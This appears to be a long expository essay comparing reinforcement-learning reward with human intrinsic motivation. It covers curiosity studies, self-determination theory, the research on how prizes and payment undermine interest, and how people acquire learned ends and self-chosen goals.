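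*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared people with RL agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated goal. The researchers measured the variety of each player's states, which is closely related to novelty, along with information gain and empowerment. Players who achieved more had more varied states and more empowerment, but not reliably more information gain, which can be high even when a player tries useless actions everywhere.

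These correlations are weaker evidence about motivation than they seem. Lidayan and colleagues counted the player's inventory as part of the state, so anyone who made more tools automatically visited more states. Someone who played well for any reason would probably score high on both measures. The comparison with machines is clearer. Adults explored better than agents trained to seek novelty or variety, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance. People have a better intrinsic reward or start with much more knowledge, and probably both.

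### Is there a reward signal behind curiosity?

All these experiments use choices as evidence of a reward, but choices don't show whether the brain actually receives one. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* summarises evidence that anticipating new knowledge activates dopamine circuits much as primary rewards do, and reports that greater curiosity improves memory. These findings are consistent with the brain receiving a reward, but the dopamine activity could also reflect value or a prediction error.

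*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that expected effort does not affect how curious people are. In RL terms, curiosity therefore looks more like the reward for getting an answer than the overall value of looking for it, which should fall when more effort is needed.

The overall level of activity in the brain's reward network also seems to be a poor measure of enjoyment. In *Motivated with joy or anxiety*, Sakaki, Murayama and colleagues (2024) had 20 people try to stop a stopwatch within 50 milliseconds of the five-second mark. In some blocks success won points, and in others failure lost them. The points were worth no money, and the researchers secretly fixed the results in advance. People felt more positive when they could win points and more anxious when they could lose them, but the reward network responded about equally to the cues for both kinds of block. Twenty people are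 too few to rule out a small difference, and the detailed pattern of activity in the striatum did differ between the two.

### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory is probably the most influential psychological account of intrinsic motivation. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, relatedness and competence. Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice, and relatedness is belonging and attachment to other people. *Learning Mechanics and Game Mechanics Under the Perspective of Self-Determination Theory* (2018) quotes Deci and Ryan as saying that the need for competence leads people to "seek challenges that are optimal for their capacities".

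RL formulas describe the need for competence better than they describe other needs, though no single formula covers it. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) takes four meanings of competence from texts on self-determination theory and matches each to existing programs. One example of each follows, where g is the goal or skill the program is pursuing.

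| Meaning of competence | What the program gets reward for |
|---|---|
| Seeing that one's action has an effect | Change in things it can affect, divided by √(visits to the new state) |
| Using a skill | log q(g \| s′), its ability to tell from the new state which skill it is using |
| Doing well at a task | −distance(s′, g), its closeness to a goal it has set itself |
| Improving one's skills | Learning progress |

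These rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a pianist can already play one piece perfectly and is slowly improving at another. Reward for doing well favours the first piece, while reward for improvement favours the second. Knowing that people need competence isn't enough to predict which piece the pianist will choose. Lintunen and colleagues argue that writing down formulas reveals such gaps. It also reveals abilities that the theory assumes, such as telling one's own effects from other events. The program in the first row of the table learns which features of the world it can control, so it would ignore the noisy screen.

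Autonomy has no close counterpart among the five formulas. Having many options, as in empowerment, is different from feeling that an action is one's own, though White did use "autonomy" for the ability to control one's surroundings. Two nurses might work the same night shift with the same tasks and the same freedom to leave, one because she believes in the work and the other because she would feel guilty if she refused. Their empowerment is equal, but according to self-determination theory, the first has more autonomy. A program that selects its own goals does not thereby endorse them.

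The five formulas also leave out relatedness, since none of them distinguishes people from objects. A programmer can easily write a reward for being near others, and simulated prey sometimes evolved one. The circuit that tracks an animal's need for company suggests that brains have something similar. But a reward for company covers only part of belonging, which also depends on whether other people care about you. Barto explicitly leaves social motivation out of his account.

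### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Psychologists and machine learning researchers often cite the same history when they explain intrinsic rewards. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, begin with Harlow's monkeys and with Ryan and Deci. But they go on to describe intrinsic reward mainly as a way to encourage behaviour that helps solve problems, such as exploration. A common method adds it to the reward for the task:

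r = λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the intrinsic part of the reward. An engineer might add a novelty bonus so that a robot finds a hidden key sooner, but would drop the bonus if the robot found the key just as quickly without it. A psychologist would call exploring only to find a key extrinsic motivation.

The definitions also differ in which rewards they count as intrinsic. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. A robot that monitors its battery could compute a reward for recharging, so this definition would count that reward as intrinsic. Psychologists, however, would normally treat eating to relieve hunger as a different kind of motivation from curiosity. Lintunen and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that the reward's formula not depend on what the agent's variables mean,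 so it excludes the reward for recharging but includes rewards for novelty.

Neither definition mentions enjoyment, although psychologists usually do. *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world* reports a survey of 250 video game players, in which empowering experiences were often positive, but with meaningful exceptions. By contrast, an agent that maximises empowerment always receives more reward when it has more empowerment.

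The weighted sum also assumes that its two parts do not affect each other. This holds for the robot, because rewarding it for the key does not change how novel each room is. But a person who starts getting paid for a hobby may find it less interesting.

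## What prizes and payment do to intrinsic motivation

The weighted sum that Yu and colleagues describe makes a definite prediction about the paid hobby. Leaving out the weights, suppose that solving a puzzle is worth 1 to someone who enjoys it and that a prize adds 2. While the prize lasts, each puzzle brings a reward of 3, and the learned value of doing puzzles rises towards 3. When the prize stops, the reward is 1 again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update is

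V ← V + 0.5 × (1 − V)

so the value falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Each step covers half the remaining distance, which means that the value approaches 1 but never drops below it. A model-based learner who hears that the prize has ended can go straight to 1, but has no reason to go lower either.

People who used to get a prize should therefore be at least as keen as people who never had one. They have to be compared with other people as well as with their earlier selves, because puzzles get stale with or without prizes. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), behaviourists made much the same prediction, expecting a reinforced behaviour to increase and then return to its old level once the reinforcement ended. Psychologists call a fall below that level the undermining effect, or sometimes the overjustification effect.

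### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

In 1971, Edward Deci reported three experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In the best known, 24 undergraduates fitted three-dimensional pieces together to match drawings, in three sessions on different days. Halfway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. Someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, one group got $1 for each puzzle solved. Before the third, the experimenter told this group that the budget would not cover any more payments. The experimenter never mentioned money to the other group.

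Between the first and third sessions, the paid group's time on the puzzles fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the control group's (quoted in Lavorata), or about a sixth of the break. With only 24 students, the result was marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues doubt that a journal would publish the paper today. They also question whether a break in the middle of an experiment is free time, since people may think they still have to perform.

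The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, its speed hardly improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. Deci treated speed as a sign of intrinsic motivation, but speed also depends on skill. And with only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could explain the result.

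The third experiment repeated the puzzle study with praise instead of money. Interest fell over the sessions in the control group but not in the praised group. In follow-up work published in 1972, Deci found that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest either.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 preschool children who already liked drawing. They promised some of the children a "good player award" for drawing, gave others the same award as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Days later, they put out the drawing materials in the classroom with no mention of awards. The children who had been promised the award spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise. Since the surprise group had received the same award for the same activity, getting a prize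 and then not getting one was not enough to put children off drawing.

Ryan and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment in which toddlers with an average age of 20 months helped an adult who had dropped something or could not reach it. Some got a toy cube for helping, some got praise, and some got no response. When the toddlers later had another chance to help, those who got cubes helped less than either of the other groups.

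### How large the effect is

By the 1990s, researchers had run about a hundred experiments on how rewards affect intrinsic motivation, and they disagreed about how to interpret them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that the negative effect was minimal and mostly irrelevant to education policy. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the idea that rewards do harm a myth.

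Deci, Koestner and Ryan analysed 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found a clear effect. They traced the earlier result to wrong numbers and misclassified studies. In a follow-up, *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. They were defending their own theory, but a more recent meta-analysis of the same kind of experiment gives similar figures. In the table, d is the difference in free-choice behaviour between rewarded and unrewarded people, measured in standard deviations.

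| Kind of reward | Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) | Later meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Tangible | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Expected | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| For taking part in the activity | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For completing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 | No reliable effect |

Praise, by contrast, increased intrinsic motivation in the 1999 analysis (d = 0.33). This explains part of the dispute, because an average over all rewards mixes some that reduce interest with others that increase it.

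An effect of −0.36 is modest. If both groups' times follow a bell curve, a person who had expected a reward would spend less time on the activity than an unrewarded person in about 60% of random pairs, compared with 50% if rewards had no effect. The effect on self-reported interest is smaller, at −0.15 for rewards for taking part and −0.17 for rewards for completing the activity.

The effect of payment also seems to depend on whether the activity is interesting. Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011) paid people for correct answers to trivia questions and found that money improved their later memory of the answers only when the questions were dull. If intrinsic and extrinsic rewards simply added together, money should have improved memory for both kinds of question, though people may remember interesting answers so well that there is little room for improvement. Memory is also only an indirect measure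 of how rewarding something is.

Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory experiments, and the field evidence is weaker. Deci's newspaper study had only eight participants. An early field experiment on performance-contingent pay was designed to test the theory he developed from these results, but did not support it. The evidence is too weak to conclude that a salary makes people enjoy their jobs less.

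### Looking for the effect in the brain

If payment makes an activity less rewarding, the brain's response to succeeding at it might shrink. Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, tested this with the stopwatch game that Sakaki and colleagues later used. The review *Neural Correlates for Intrinsic Motivational Deficits of Schizophrenia* lists the sample as 28 people. In the first scanning session, half of them expected money for each success, and the others got a comparable sum afterwards as a surprise. In the second session, nobody could earn money for successes. After each session, participants had free time outside the scanner in which they could keep playing.

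The group that had expected money played less in its free time. In the first session, success activated the striatum and midbrain in both groups, but more strongly in the paid group. In the second session, the response was weaker in the paid group. Murayama and colleagues argue that this challenges RL theories that assume more money always increases motivation. They suggest that the brain's valuation system combines the value of the money with the value of the task.

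Two larger experiments did not find the same pattern. In *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014) scanned 64 people as they counted differences between pairs of pictures. For a third of the session, one group got €1 for each correct answer, another read "Very well done! Way to go!", and a control group saw only the result. Payment increased activity in the striatum and midbrain, but when it stopped, activity did not drop below the control group's. After the praise stopped, activity was higher than in the control group. The paid group rated the puzzles the most fun, at 5.36 out of 7 against 4.89 for the control group, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

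This is a weaker test of behaviour than Deci's because participants had no free-choice period. Albrecht and colleagues measured motivation by the number of puzzles solved, and a bored person in a scanner may solve as many as an interested one.

Ayabe, in *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, went back to the stopwatch game and did include free time. The 54 participants got 200 yen for each success, recorded applause for each success, or neither. Everyone then played a second session without rewards. Ayabe counted how many games they chose to play during three minutes of free time after each session, and estimated the change:

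| Reward in first session | Change in games played | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.17 | −2.96 to 0.19 |
| Money | −1.80 | −4.01 to −0.45 |
| Applause | −1.42 | −3.44 to 0.17 |

Ayabe correctly emphasises that the decline was reliable only in the money group, but testing the additive prediction requires comparing that decline with the control group's. The money group's decline was only 0.61 games larger (difference in change −0.61, interval −2.78 to 1.56), so the experiment is compatible with either a substantial undermining effect or none.

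The brain results were clearer, and were the opposite of Murayama and colleagues'. Activity in reward-related regions declined in the control group but not in either group that had received rewards. Ayabe interprets this activity as "liking" in Berridge and Robinson's sense, and concludes that rewards preserved people's liking for the game while money reduced their wanting. But participants' own ratings of enjoyment fell in both rewarded groups and not in the control group. Changes in brain activity were also almost uncorrelated (−0.10) with changes in how much people played.

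None of these scans reliably measures intrinsic reward, because the overall activity of the reward network is a poor guide to enjoyment. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* reports the psychologist Kim's argument that interest and external rewards use the same dopamine circuitry, so the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is less useful than it seems. But shared circuitry does not show that the brain simply adds interest and external rewards together. Sakaki and colleagues cite their own 2023 finding that the pattern of activity in the reward network depends on whether people play for money or for enjoyment.

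### Why interest might fall below its old level

The simplest explanation, that people who are paid do more of the activity and get tired of it, may account for part of Deci's result. A learner whose intrinsic reward comes from novelty or learning progress would have less left to gain after doing more of it. But this does not explain the results with surprise awards, since the children who received them had done the drawing too.

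Another possibility is contrast with the lost prize. An unpaid puzzle might feel worse than it used to because the person compares it with a paid one. Suppose disappointment takes away half of the gap between the expected reward and the actual one:

felt reward = r − 0.5 × (expected − r)

When someone expects a reward of 3 and gets 1, the puzzle feels worth 0. As the expectation falls to 2 and then 1.5, the felt reward rises to 0.5 and then 0.75. Contrast therefore predicts a temporary dip after any reward that people have come to expect, including praise. Neither Deci's praised students nor Albrecht and colleagues' participants showed this dip. But praise might also make people feel more competent, which could hide a dip, so contrast may still partly explain the effect of money.

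People might instead infer that an activity they get paid for must be dull. In RL terms, this is a credit assignment error. A learner who receives a total reward of 3 and credits 2.5 of it to the money will value the puzzle at only 0.5. The reward function can still be a plain sum, because the error is in the learner's estimate. If the learner then does unpaid puzzles, each one brings a reward of 1, and the estimate rises to 0.75 after the first and 0.875 after the second, but a learner who avoids puzzles never corrects it.

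Lepper describes good evidence for this account in the interview *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*. When children have to do one activity to be allowed to do another, they find the first less attractive and the second more attractive. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the required activity would instead gain value because it leads to something good, as the tone did by leading to cheese.

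The inference account explains the toddlers' behavior less well, because they seem too young to reason about why they help. Adults don't seem to hold the theory consciously either. Most people who were asked to predict the result of an undermining experiment expected the reward to increase intrinsic motivation. Deci's students and Murayama and colleagues' players had also done some unpaid trials before their last free period, which should have begun to correct a mistaken estimate.

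Deci's explanation is that payment can make people feel controlled, which takes away the sense of acting by choice. An RL model can represent this by including the person's perceived reason for acting in the state. For example, R(puzzle, own choice) might be 1 and R(puzzle, for the money) 0.4. If the payment adds 2, a paid puzzle would be worth 2.4 instead of 3. If the person still feels they are doing puzzles for money after the payments end, an unpaid puzzle would be worth 0.4 instead of 1.

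This account best fits the differences between kinds of reward. A surprise reward can't have controlled what someone did before receiving it, and pay for turning up doesn't control what people do once they are there. A reward for doing well is controlling but also tells people they are competent, which may be why it does less harm than a reward for taking part. Ryan and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which praise increased intrinsic motivation only if it was worded as information rather than pressure, which is hard to explain as a contrast effect. The account's main weakness is that researchers often judge how controlling a reward is from its type. Unless they also measure how controlled people feel, they can explain almost any result by relabelling the reward.

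Finally, payment might change the reward function itself, so that R(puzzle) drops from 1 to 0.5 and stays there. Neither unpaid practice nor a new setting in which the person felt free would restore it. The evidence for such a lasting change is poor. Reported interest falls only slightly on average, the brain studies have conflicting results, and the laboratory experiments did not include enough unpaid practice to show whether interest recovered.

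### Human reward as a sum

The undermining experiments count against a model that adds a fixed amount for the activity to a fixed amount for the prize and assumes the learner estimates both correctly. They do not show that the brain never adds rewards together, since people may add them but misjudge one of the amounts. Deci did not dispute that payment motivates people while it lasts, and an additive model may work well for dull tasks, where there is little enjoyment to lose.

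A modeller can repair the sum by letting the intrinsic part depend on the perceived reason for acting:

r = r_int(activity, perceived reason) + r_ext

The drawback is that the activity and the size of the payment no longer determine the reward. Two of the three groups in Lepper's study got the same award for drawing. To predict which of those children would go back to the pens, the model would need to include whether each child had been drawing to get the award.

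## Learned ends and self-chosen goals

A newborn has no interest in a "good player award", but a four-year-old may want one badly. The child may have learned that awards lead to things that were already rewarding, such as a parent's attention. Or awards may have become rewarding in themselves, in which case the child's reward function has changed.

Rigoli distinguishes between a means and an end. In his example, someone opens the fridge to get a chocolate bar. The chocolate has a reward of 10 and the fridge has a reward of 0, so the fridge is only a means. If the person stopped liking chocolate, the fridge would lose its appeal too. An end keeps its appeal even if the things it leads to lose theirs. An activity can be both, like running for someone who enjoys it and also wants to be healthy.

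### A cue that outlasts its food

The mouse that pressed a lever just to switch on a tone showed conditioned reinforcement, in which an animal works for a cue that has regularly come before food. But it might have pressed because it expected cheese to follow. A researcher can check this with a devaluation test, making the food unpleasant and seeing whether the animal still works for the cue.

Rigoli relies mainly on a devaluation test that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, the rats got a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water. They still pressed it, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end.

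The lever was new, so the rats were not repeating an old habit. But a stored value could explain the result without a change in the reward function. After three trials, the tone in the cheese example had a value of 0.875. If the mouse then gets sick from cheese that comes without the tone, a model-free learner leaves the tone's value at 0.875. Pressing the lever still produces a positive prediction error, although the reward for the tone has always been 0.

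Rigoli anticipates this objection and calls it too strict. He argues that when an animal plans, the stored value of a cue can serve as the cue's reward. This is reasonable for an animal that plans, but the rats could have learned to press the lever by trial and error, without planning. The experiment shows that they weren't pressing only to get sugar, but not that their reward function had changed.

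A further test is to keep presenting the cue without food.

| What the cue is to the rat | Once the food is sickening | After many cues without food |
|---|---|---|
| A means to food | Stops working for the cue | Stops |
| A stored value under a fixed reward function | Keeps working at first | Stops |
| A lasting addition to the reward function | Keeps working | Keeps working |

If the tone had gained a lasting reward of 0.5, its value would fall to 0.5 without cheese and stay there. Under a fixed reward function, it would fall towards 0. Rigoli reports that cues gradually stop motivating animals when no innate reward follows, which fits a fixed reward function best. An addition to the reward function that always faded once the food stopped would be hard to tell apart from a stored value.

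The fading may not be complete. Animals that have stopped salivating at a cue can start again when they meet it in a different cage. It is an open question whether they would also start working for the cue again.

Responses to cues further removed from food may depend less on the food's value. In a 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. This result is only suggestive, because Rescorla measured how the animals reacted to the cues, not whether they would work to obtain them. If the same is true of work, people could easily go on pursuing money or good grades after losing interest in whatever first made them attractive.

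Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured learned ends because they simplify planning. A chess player cannot work out every consequence of a move, and someone who seeks money for its own sake doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy. He also cites evidence that people mostly acquire their ethical values by the end of adolescence and then keep them. But this is weak evidence for lasting ends, because other people may go on rewarding those values with approval.

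### Images that count as success

Conditioned reinforcement takes repeated experience, but people can adopt a new goal as soon as someone tells them what counts as success. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) tested whether reaching such a goal works like a reward in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*. Participants learned by trial and error which choices tended to succeed. Success brought either points or an abstract image that the researchers had identified as the goal. Participants saw each image only once, so it could not have gained value through repeated pairing with another reward.

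People learned from the images, though less well than from points. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, reports that the images produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as people took in the goal. The prefrontal cortex supports executive function, which includes keeping a task's rules in mind and acting on them. An earlier version, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people who did better on a separate test of executive function learned better from goals, but not from points. McDougle and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex prepares the reward circuits to respond to the goal image. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because it is correlational.

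Molinaro and Collins repeated the comparison with a simpler task in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Before each picture, they saw which outcome to aim for, either "+1" or an image labelled "Goal".

| Experiment | People | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
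|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal image or point. They rarely made mistakes, and those who made more mistakes with goal images than with points did not learn noticeably worse from the images. So forgetting the goal explains little of the gap in learning.

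Molinaro and Collins also measured working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. In the first experiment, people with better working memory learned faster from both points (correlation 0.47) and goal images (0.39). This doesn't fit well with the earlier finding that executive function matters only for goals, although the tasks differed. Good working memory may help people learn from any feedback, whether or not it also helps turn a goal into a reward.

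Participants said that getting a goal image felt less rewarding than getting points. But when the goal image stayed the same, they gradually came to like it more than the "Nongoal" image, so it may have acquired some value of its own.

A goal seems to take less effort once a person can reduce it to a rule. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) first varied the number of goal images in a block of trials from one to four. The 54 participants learned less well when there were more goal images, even though only one was relevant on each trial. In a second experiment, with 51 people, the outcomes were figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals (for example, every filled figure was a goal), while in others people had to consider all three features.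 People learned which keys to press better when one feature was enough, although the number of goal figures was the same.

Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a simple reward function and store it in long-term memory, which frees working memory for learning. In support of this, each person tended to learn better in the conditions where they collected goals faster. But the experiments don't show that anyone came to want filled figures for their own sake. To find out, researchers would have to see whether people still worked for them after the task ended.

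### Reward as a comparison with a goal

Molinaro and Collins describe outcomes that match a person's goal as a third class of reward, alongside primary and secondary rewards. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the outcome matches the current goal and 0 otherwise, so the same image can be worth 1 on one trial and 0 on the next if the goal changes.

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed a related view in 2019, arguing that animals compare their current state with a desired one and try to reduce the distance. This extends the homeostatic account from bodily setpoints to goals of any kind. Suppose someone with £600 wants to save £1,000. A gift of £100 reduces the distance from £400 to £300, so its reward is 100. Under the matching rule, the gift would bring no reward, because the person still hasn't reached the goal.

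The distance to a savings goal should count only the shortfall. If it also counted any excess, the £100 gift to someone who had £600 and wanted only £600 would count as a punishment, with a reward of −100, as a third meal did for the animal that had eaten enough. Neither definition explains why the person chose that goal.

Rigoli doubts that a goal set by instruction is an end. Participants might want the goal image only because getting it pleases the experimenter, relieves boredom or makes them feel capable. A devaluation test might help here too. The experimenter could say halfway through that the goal images no longer matter, then see whether participants learn a new response that produces one. If they don't, the images were probably only a means.

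### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Outside the laboratory, people often have to choose their own goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule they might use. An agent chooses a goal using a "subjective function", a score that depends on the agent's current state, including what it has learned so far. It then gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching that goal and learns how to reach it by standard reinforcement learning.

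Gershman's suggested score is the expected prediction error, the discounted total of the prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing the goal. Writing V̂ for the agent's estimate of value, the total begins

U = E[(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + …]

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The rewards add up to the true value V, which leaves

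U = V − V̂

The estimates cancel only if they stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose someone learning to juggle estimates the value of trying at 0.4, when its true value is 1. If each success closes half the gap, the pull of the goal changes as follows:

| Stage | True value | Estimated value | Pull of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first success | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
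| After one success | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After two successes | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| After many successes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The person then moves on to something else. An unreachable goal has a true value of 0, so it doesn't motivate the person either. An agent that chose goals by value alone would keep returning to the nearest easy one.

The rule also protects against cheating by an agent that chooses its own rewards. Such an agent could rate every state highly, but once it expected every state to be that good, V and V̂ would be equal and the pull would be 0.

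People do go back to things they already know are good. To allow for this, Gershman adds a weight α, between 0 and 1, on ordinary value:

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

If α is 0.2, the pull of juggling starts at 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 and is still 0.2 after the person has mastered it.

Gershman connects the falling pull with hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to good things. He cites a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, which found that lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. Another study found that a food becomes less pleasant as people keep eating it. Rutledge's finding that happiness depends on recent prediction errors also fits the theory.

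Hedonic adaptation is fairly weak support for Gershman's rule, partly because the homeostatic model also predicts that food becomes less rewarding as a person eats. More importantly, hedonic adaptation is a change in how an outcome feels, which is different from the choice of goals that Gershman's rule describes. For example, someone may stop enjoying a pay rise within months and still want the next one.

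Studies of play bear more directly on how people choose goals. In a 2023 experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil from low on a wall or jump for a higher one. Most took the low pencil when asked to fetch one, but they tended to jump when invited to make a game of it. Gershman suggests that children choose goals with less predictable results, from which they can learn what they are able to do, though they may also simply enjoy jumping.

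A more basic difficulty is that the agent has to predict that its own estimate is too low. If it knew the true value, it could correct the estimate immediately, and the pull would vanish before affecting its behavior. It therefore needs some other clue that the estimate is low, such as recent improvement, which would make the theory much like the learning-progress account of curiosity.

The theory also lets researchers assume that estimates are either too high or too low. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Gershman's explanation is that people whose estimates are too high expect bad surprises and put them off. Pigeons sometimes prefer an option that gives food half as often if coloured lights signal early whether food is coming. For them, he assumes that the estimates are too low. Unless researchers measure the estimates separately,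 the theory can explain both seeking and avoiding information.

Gershman presents no new experiments or simulations, and he leaves open whether the theory can predict which goals people choose. One of his examples of an arbitrary goal is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Surprise may explain the first few hundred visits. After that, he was presumably pursuing the record itself, and the theory would have to explain why that goal kept motivating him for so long.

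### Ends learned from other people

People may also pick up ends from each other. Rigoli uses the term "imitative incentive learning" for coming to value something because other people pursue it. This is hard to demonstrate, because watching others also teaches people what is useful. In a 2004 study, people who had read about someone trying to earn money pursued money more, but only if they were already interested in it. The story seems to have activated an end they already had rather than created one.

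Rigoli's best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to get them. Afterwards, discs improved their performance on a new task.

The children had never exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves. But the children might have guessed that discs were good for something, since other children were getting them. This is hard to rule out with a devaluation test, because the researcher would need to know what the children expected to get from the discs.

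A parent's approval is a more direct influence, but it stops when the parent leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated this in *Value Internalization*, using a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. The agent lost 0.045 points of reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. Ignoring discounting, a four-step trip earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. After 6,000 attempts the caregiver left, and a standard RL agent soon stopped going to the square.

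A second agent used the caregiver's rewards to train a neural network that predicted the reward for any action in any state. When the caregiver left, the agent used the network's predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

Agents could also learn new behaviour from the internal reward. An agent trained with one obstacle used this reward to learn grids with five, and did better than an agent that could no longer learn. In another version, a second player could not reach a goal until the agent moved a boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when the second player reached the goal. The agent kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left.

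With a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the square less often, because it had found a loop that the network wrongly rated as good. Even accurate training can turn a means into an end. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had instead rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

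The simulation shows that an internal copy of a caregiver's rewards would let a learner manage without the caregiver, but it doesn't show that children make such a copy. The persistence also comes partly from the design, because the network trains only while the caregiver is present and the agent never learns that approval has stopped. A child does notice when approval stops, and may change as a result.

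### A fixed reward function underneath

The human reward function can still be treated as unchanging if the current goal is part of the state, as hunger was for the mouse. A single function then gives R(image A, goal A) = 1 and R(image A, goal B) = 0. Gershman accepts that this is always possible, because any agent that chooses its own goals can be rewritten as one with a single reward function over a larger set of states.

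No behaviour could prove this rewriting wrong, so it predicts very little. The fixed function would have to cover every image an experimenter might choose as a goal, and it wouldn't explain why the person has one goal and not another. Gershman also notes that people often stick with poor goals for too long. An agent that chooses a goal and then concentrates on reaching it could easily make this mistake, while one that compared all its options at every step should give up sooner.

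A more specific claim, which could turn out to be wrong, is that people have a fixed set of innate rewards, such as food and approval, and that everything else gets its value by leading to them. This explains the rat results well enough, since the cue eventually loses its effect without food. The goal image results are harder to explain, because people learned from images they had never seen before. A defender could reply that years of praise have made success valuable in general, and that participants recognised each image as a sign of success. The learned value would then belong to success, and working memory would determine which image counted as success.

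For Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's standard agent, reaching the square had only a learned value, which disappeared once the caregiver's reward stopped. Their agent with an internal reward carried on and learned to reach the square in new grids. A person who keeps a childhood value among people who share it could be like either agent, because the approval has never stopped. A better test would be to study people who have lived for years among others who don't care about that value, and see whether they still find new ways to act on it.

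## Do people aim at their reward?

The simulated caregiver's reward had two roles, as reward does throughout standard RL. It provided the feedback that corrected the agent's estimates, and it defined success, because the best policy was the one that collected the most reward. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, separates these roles to ask what a human reward function would be. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, turns them into two requirements. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, and it should be what people are ultimately trying to achieve. It is not obvious that anything in a human being meets both.

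In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward r trains the agent through the prediction error, and the best policy is the one that maximises its discounted total. But this definition doesn't settle what a particular learner's choices are directed at bringing about, which researchers call its optimisation target. A mouse that runs to the food tray may be after the cheese, or after the signal that cheese causes in its brain. As long as cheese is the only source of the signal, the mouse will behave the same way in either case.

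### The innate signal

Nativism identifies human reward with signals triggered from birth by a few kinds of event, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. This view suits the teaching role very well. Butlin similarly defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning. The word "innate" is needed because learned values also drive learning, as when the tone strengthened the mouse's lever-pressing. Butlin counts food and some social interactions as rewards, but not ice cream, books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value.

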